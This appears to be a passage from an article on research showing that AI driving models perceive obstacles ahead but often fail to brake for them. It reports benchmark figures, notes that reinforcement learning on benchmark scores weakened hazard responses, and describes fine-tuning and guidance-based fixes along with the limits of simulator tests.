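The effect is still limited. Replacing Alpamayo 1.5's generated explanation with an order to stop immediately raised the share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of the plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no substituted explanation changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

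### Plans that follow the car's speed

A month earlier, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated the same failure in Alpamayo 1.5 in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. The group, from the Polytechnic University of Milan, Stanford and NVIDIA, placed obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car in a simulator. In 58% of the plans, the car drove into the space the obstacle occupied.

Using the model's internal image data, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether an obstacle was there. Yet this information had little influence on how far the car planned to travel. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed that distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

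In another test, the researchers turned a stopped car so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

In 273 real scenes, the planned distance also rose with the car's speed but was unrelated to the distance to the nearest stationary object. This evidence is weaker because most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which did not require braking.

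The habit arises because good drivers slow down early, so recordings almost never show a car going fast towards a stationary object in its lane. A model that imitates these drivers learns that the car usually continues at about its present speed.

### Better scores and weaker reactions

More training of the usual kind made this worse. ReCogDrive's developers released a version from each of its three training stages. In the first, its language model learned to answer questions about driving and predict paths. In the second, the system learned to imitate human drivers. In the third, reinforcement learning rewarded it for high *NAVSIM* scores.

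| ReCogDrive version | *NAVSIM* score | Gain, crossing pedestrian | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After language-model training | 84.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| After imitation | 86.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The gains apply to cases with two seconds of warning and speeds below 20 km/h. SimWAM showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 90.3 to 91.9, but its gain for stationary cars fell from 6.1 to 4.1 points.

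The first two versions of ReCogDrive also produce their paths in different ways, so imitation may not fully explain the largest drop. But a developer who chose between versions by benchmark score would have picked the one that reacted least to a person in the road.

### Why rewards alone would not have taught it to stop

An obvious remedy is to add the edited scenes to the reinforcement learning. As in Alpamayo-R1's training, ReCogDrive's method makes the higher-scoring plans for each scene more likely. It compares each plan with the others in its group:

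advantage = (reward of this plan − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

If every plan hits the pedestrian and gets the same reward, there is nothing to prefer and the model learns nothing from that scene.

Theodoridis and colleagues checked how often this would happen in 300 edited scenes. Even with 32 plans per scene, four times the usual number, the rewards differed in only 79 scenes, and training would have made a safe plan more likely in just four. In the 100 scenes with a stationary car, the rewards never differed.

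Training on many of the other differences would have taught the wrong behavior. *NAVSIM*'s reward depends on a simulation of how the car follows the plan, and the simulated car sometimes avoided hitting a pedestrian even though the planned path went through them.

Learning by trial and error can therefore reinforce a third option only if the model sometimes tries it, and ReCogDrive almost never tried to stop. A method that deliberately tried more varied plans might do better.

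### Teaching it with 276 training steps

The researchers instead showed ReCogDrive what to do. They kept the human driver's path and changed only the speed along it, so that the car would stop one metre before the object. If that required braking at more than 8 metres per second squared, they used 8 and accepted a collision at a lower speed.

Suppose the car is doing 30 km/h and the pedestrian is 1.5 seconds, or 12.5 metres, ahead. The car has 11.5 metres to stop, so the target plan is to brake at 3 metres per second squared. With half a second of warning, the car would still be doing about 6 km/h when it reached the pedestrian, even under full braking.

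A model trained only on these plans might learn to brake whenever an image looked edited. To prevent this, an equal number of training scenes had the same kinds of object about 4 metres to the side, and the correct plan in those scenes was to drive on. The remaining third of the training scenes were unedited.

The training started from the version of ReCogDrive that had learned by imitation and ran for 276 steps. It changed only the part that produces the path and left the language model as it was.

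| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, same kinds of object as in training | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Safety gain, animals | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| *NAVSIM* score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

These figures are averages over all four warning times. The animals were camels, horses, cows, deer and sheep, none of which had appeared in the additional training. The repaired model also seldom braked without cause. In the original scenes, it planned a substantially shorter distance than before in only 0.9% of cases.

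This is good evidence that ReCogDrive's language model could already recognise a blocked path, but that the part that produces the car's path had not learned to respond. It also measures how well a fix carries over to related hazards, a measurement Mobileye had not published for Meteor. The gain for animals was about two-thirds of the gain for the object types used in training.

But in every hazardous training example, the car braked along its original path. None showed it steering through a gap or onto a verge. The model usefully learned to apply a known response to new objects, but it did not discover a response it hadn't been shown.

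### Adding the brake without retraining

Cercola and colleagues repaired Alpamayo 1.5 without training it. They added a correction to each of the small steps in which its action generator refines the controls:

new controls = old controls + δ × predicted direction − η × slope of the penalty

The penalty grows the further the plan goes past a safe stopping point. Subtracting the penalty's slope moves the controls towards a plan that stops in time, and η sets the strength of this correction.

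When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that entered its space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures at those simulated sites happened when the obstacle was only 8 metres away.

They also tested the correction in simulations where the model kept replanning as it approached a stopped car. In the 24 scenes that required braking, the original model hit the car 13 times and the corrected model never did. Alpamayo could evidently stop safely, but its usual inputs did not always make it do so.

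However, the correction was always switched on in that test, and someone had to supply the stopping point. The researchers then tried to estimate from the model's own image data whether there was an obstacle and how far away it was. At simulated sites not used to develop the estimate, this reduced failures from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% using the exact position. In simulations built from real recordings, the method had trouble telling stopped vehicles from moving ones, so it was not ready to decide when to brake.

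Ordinary automatic emergency brakes, such as the Volvo system that Uber had switched off in Tempe, also use a separate rule to override the driver or planner. A car can therefore benefit from this kind of override without a model that reasons about it in words.

### Many hazards and few responses

Theodoridis and colleagues argue that the range of unusual scenarios is open-ended, but handling them takes a much smaller set of behaviours. Developers could teach those behaviours directly and rely on the model to apply them in the right situations.

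If they are right, Koopman's long list of hazards matters less. Suppose a car meets a hazard it can't handle every 100,000 miles, and stopping is the right response to 90% of these hazards, whatever their type. A car that always stopped in time would go a million miles between failures. One that stopped in time for only half the hazards would go about 182,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but the repaired ReCogDrive's success rate with real vehicles is close to half.

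Like the animal results, some results from a driving simulator support the argument. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair is familiar, and the other has the same roads and traffic plus something that was absent from the models' training. The tests are closed-loop. The table gives the average fall in score for the four strongest of seven models.

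| What the car had to do | Example | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore something harmless | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4.4% |
| Slow or stop for something unfamiliar | An animal crossing instead of a person | 7.2% |
| Steer round something unfamiliar | Roadworks without the usual warning sign | 33.6% |
| Behave in a way rarely seen in training | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |

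Slowing down carried over well to new objects, but steering did not. One model steered round roadworks only when it recognised the traffic cones. Without them, its score fell from 100 to 0, even though the simulator gave the model the exact position of every object.

This difference matters for third options because "steer round it" is a single behaviour, but to carry it out the car has to find a particular gap and judge whether it will stay open. Braking along the original path requires no such search. Arab and colleagues list only three manoeuvres beyond braking (steering round the obstacle, drifting round it, and drifting to soften the impact), but these cover a great many possible paths.

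A model can also fail to use a response it already has. The four strongest models could all stop for ordinary traffic, but they all scored 0 when a wall blocked the road. Most of the walls had a photograph of a road on them, and some models treated the picture as more road. The 53.6% figure probably exaggerates the effect of novelty, because many of the familiar routes in that group had no obstacle. But the new routes could be solved, since a hand-written program with exact information about the scene solved nearly all of them.

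Choosing among a few responses can also be difficult. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) added 21 kinds of hazard to real driving images, and seven planners drove into the hazard in 78% to 92% of cases. They note that a car may need to stop for a vehicle that blocks its lane, yield to the same vehicle if it is crossing a junction, or drive round it if there is room.

The claim is therefore plausible for braking, where the car mainly has to recognise that its path is blocked. It is much less convincing for hazards where the car must choose between stopping and moving, or find a way through.

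### Research models and single plans

ReactBench-AD is an open-loop test, but a car on the road replans several times a second and might brake harder a moment later. For Alpamayo 1.5, at least, replanning did not solve the problem. Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 simulated scenes and let the model replan. It had a frontal collision in about four out of five scenes, compared with one in four without the vehicle, even though gentle braking would have been enough to avoid hitting it.

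The main test also has only three kinds of object and one situation, an obstacle close ahead. The test begins too late for the car to slow down early, although a standing pedestrian would normally be visible from much further away. Only one model received the extra training, and nobody has tested that version in closed-loop driving.

No human drivers were tested on these scenes either. The average Iowa driver took 1.14 seconds to reach the brake, and so would have hit an object one second ahead before braking. With two seconds of warning, that driver could probably have stopped from 20 km/h.

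None of the six models is a deployed robotaxi system. ReCogDrive and the two world-action models received a single image from one front camera, while Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar. Waymo's cars also have a separate checking layer, which might reject many of these plans before the car followed them. Companies could measure this by running the same edited scenes through their complete systems, though they would have to add each object to the radar and lidar data.
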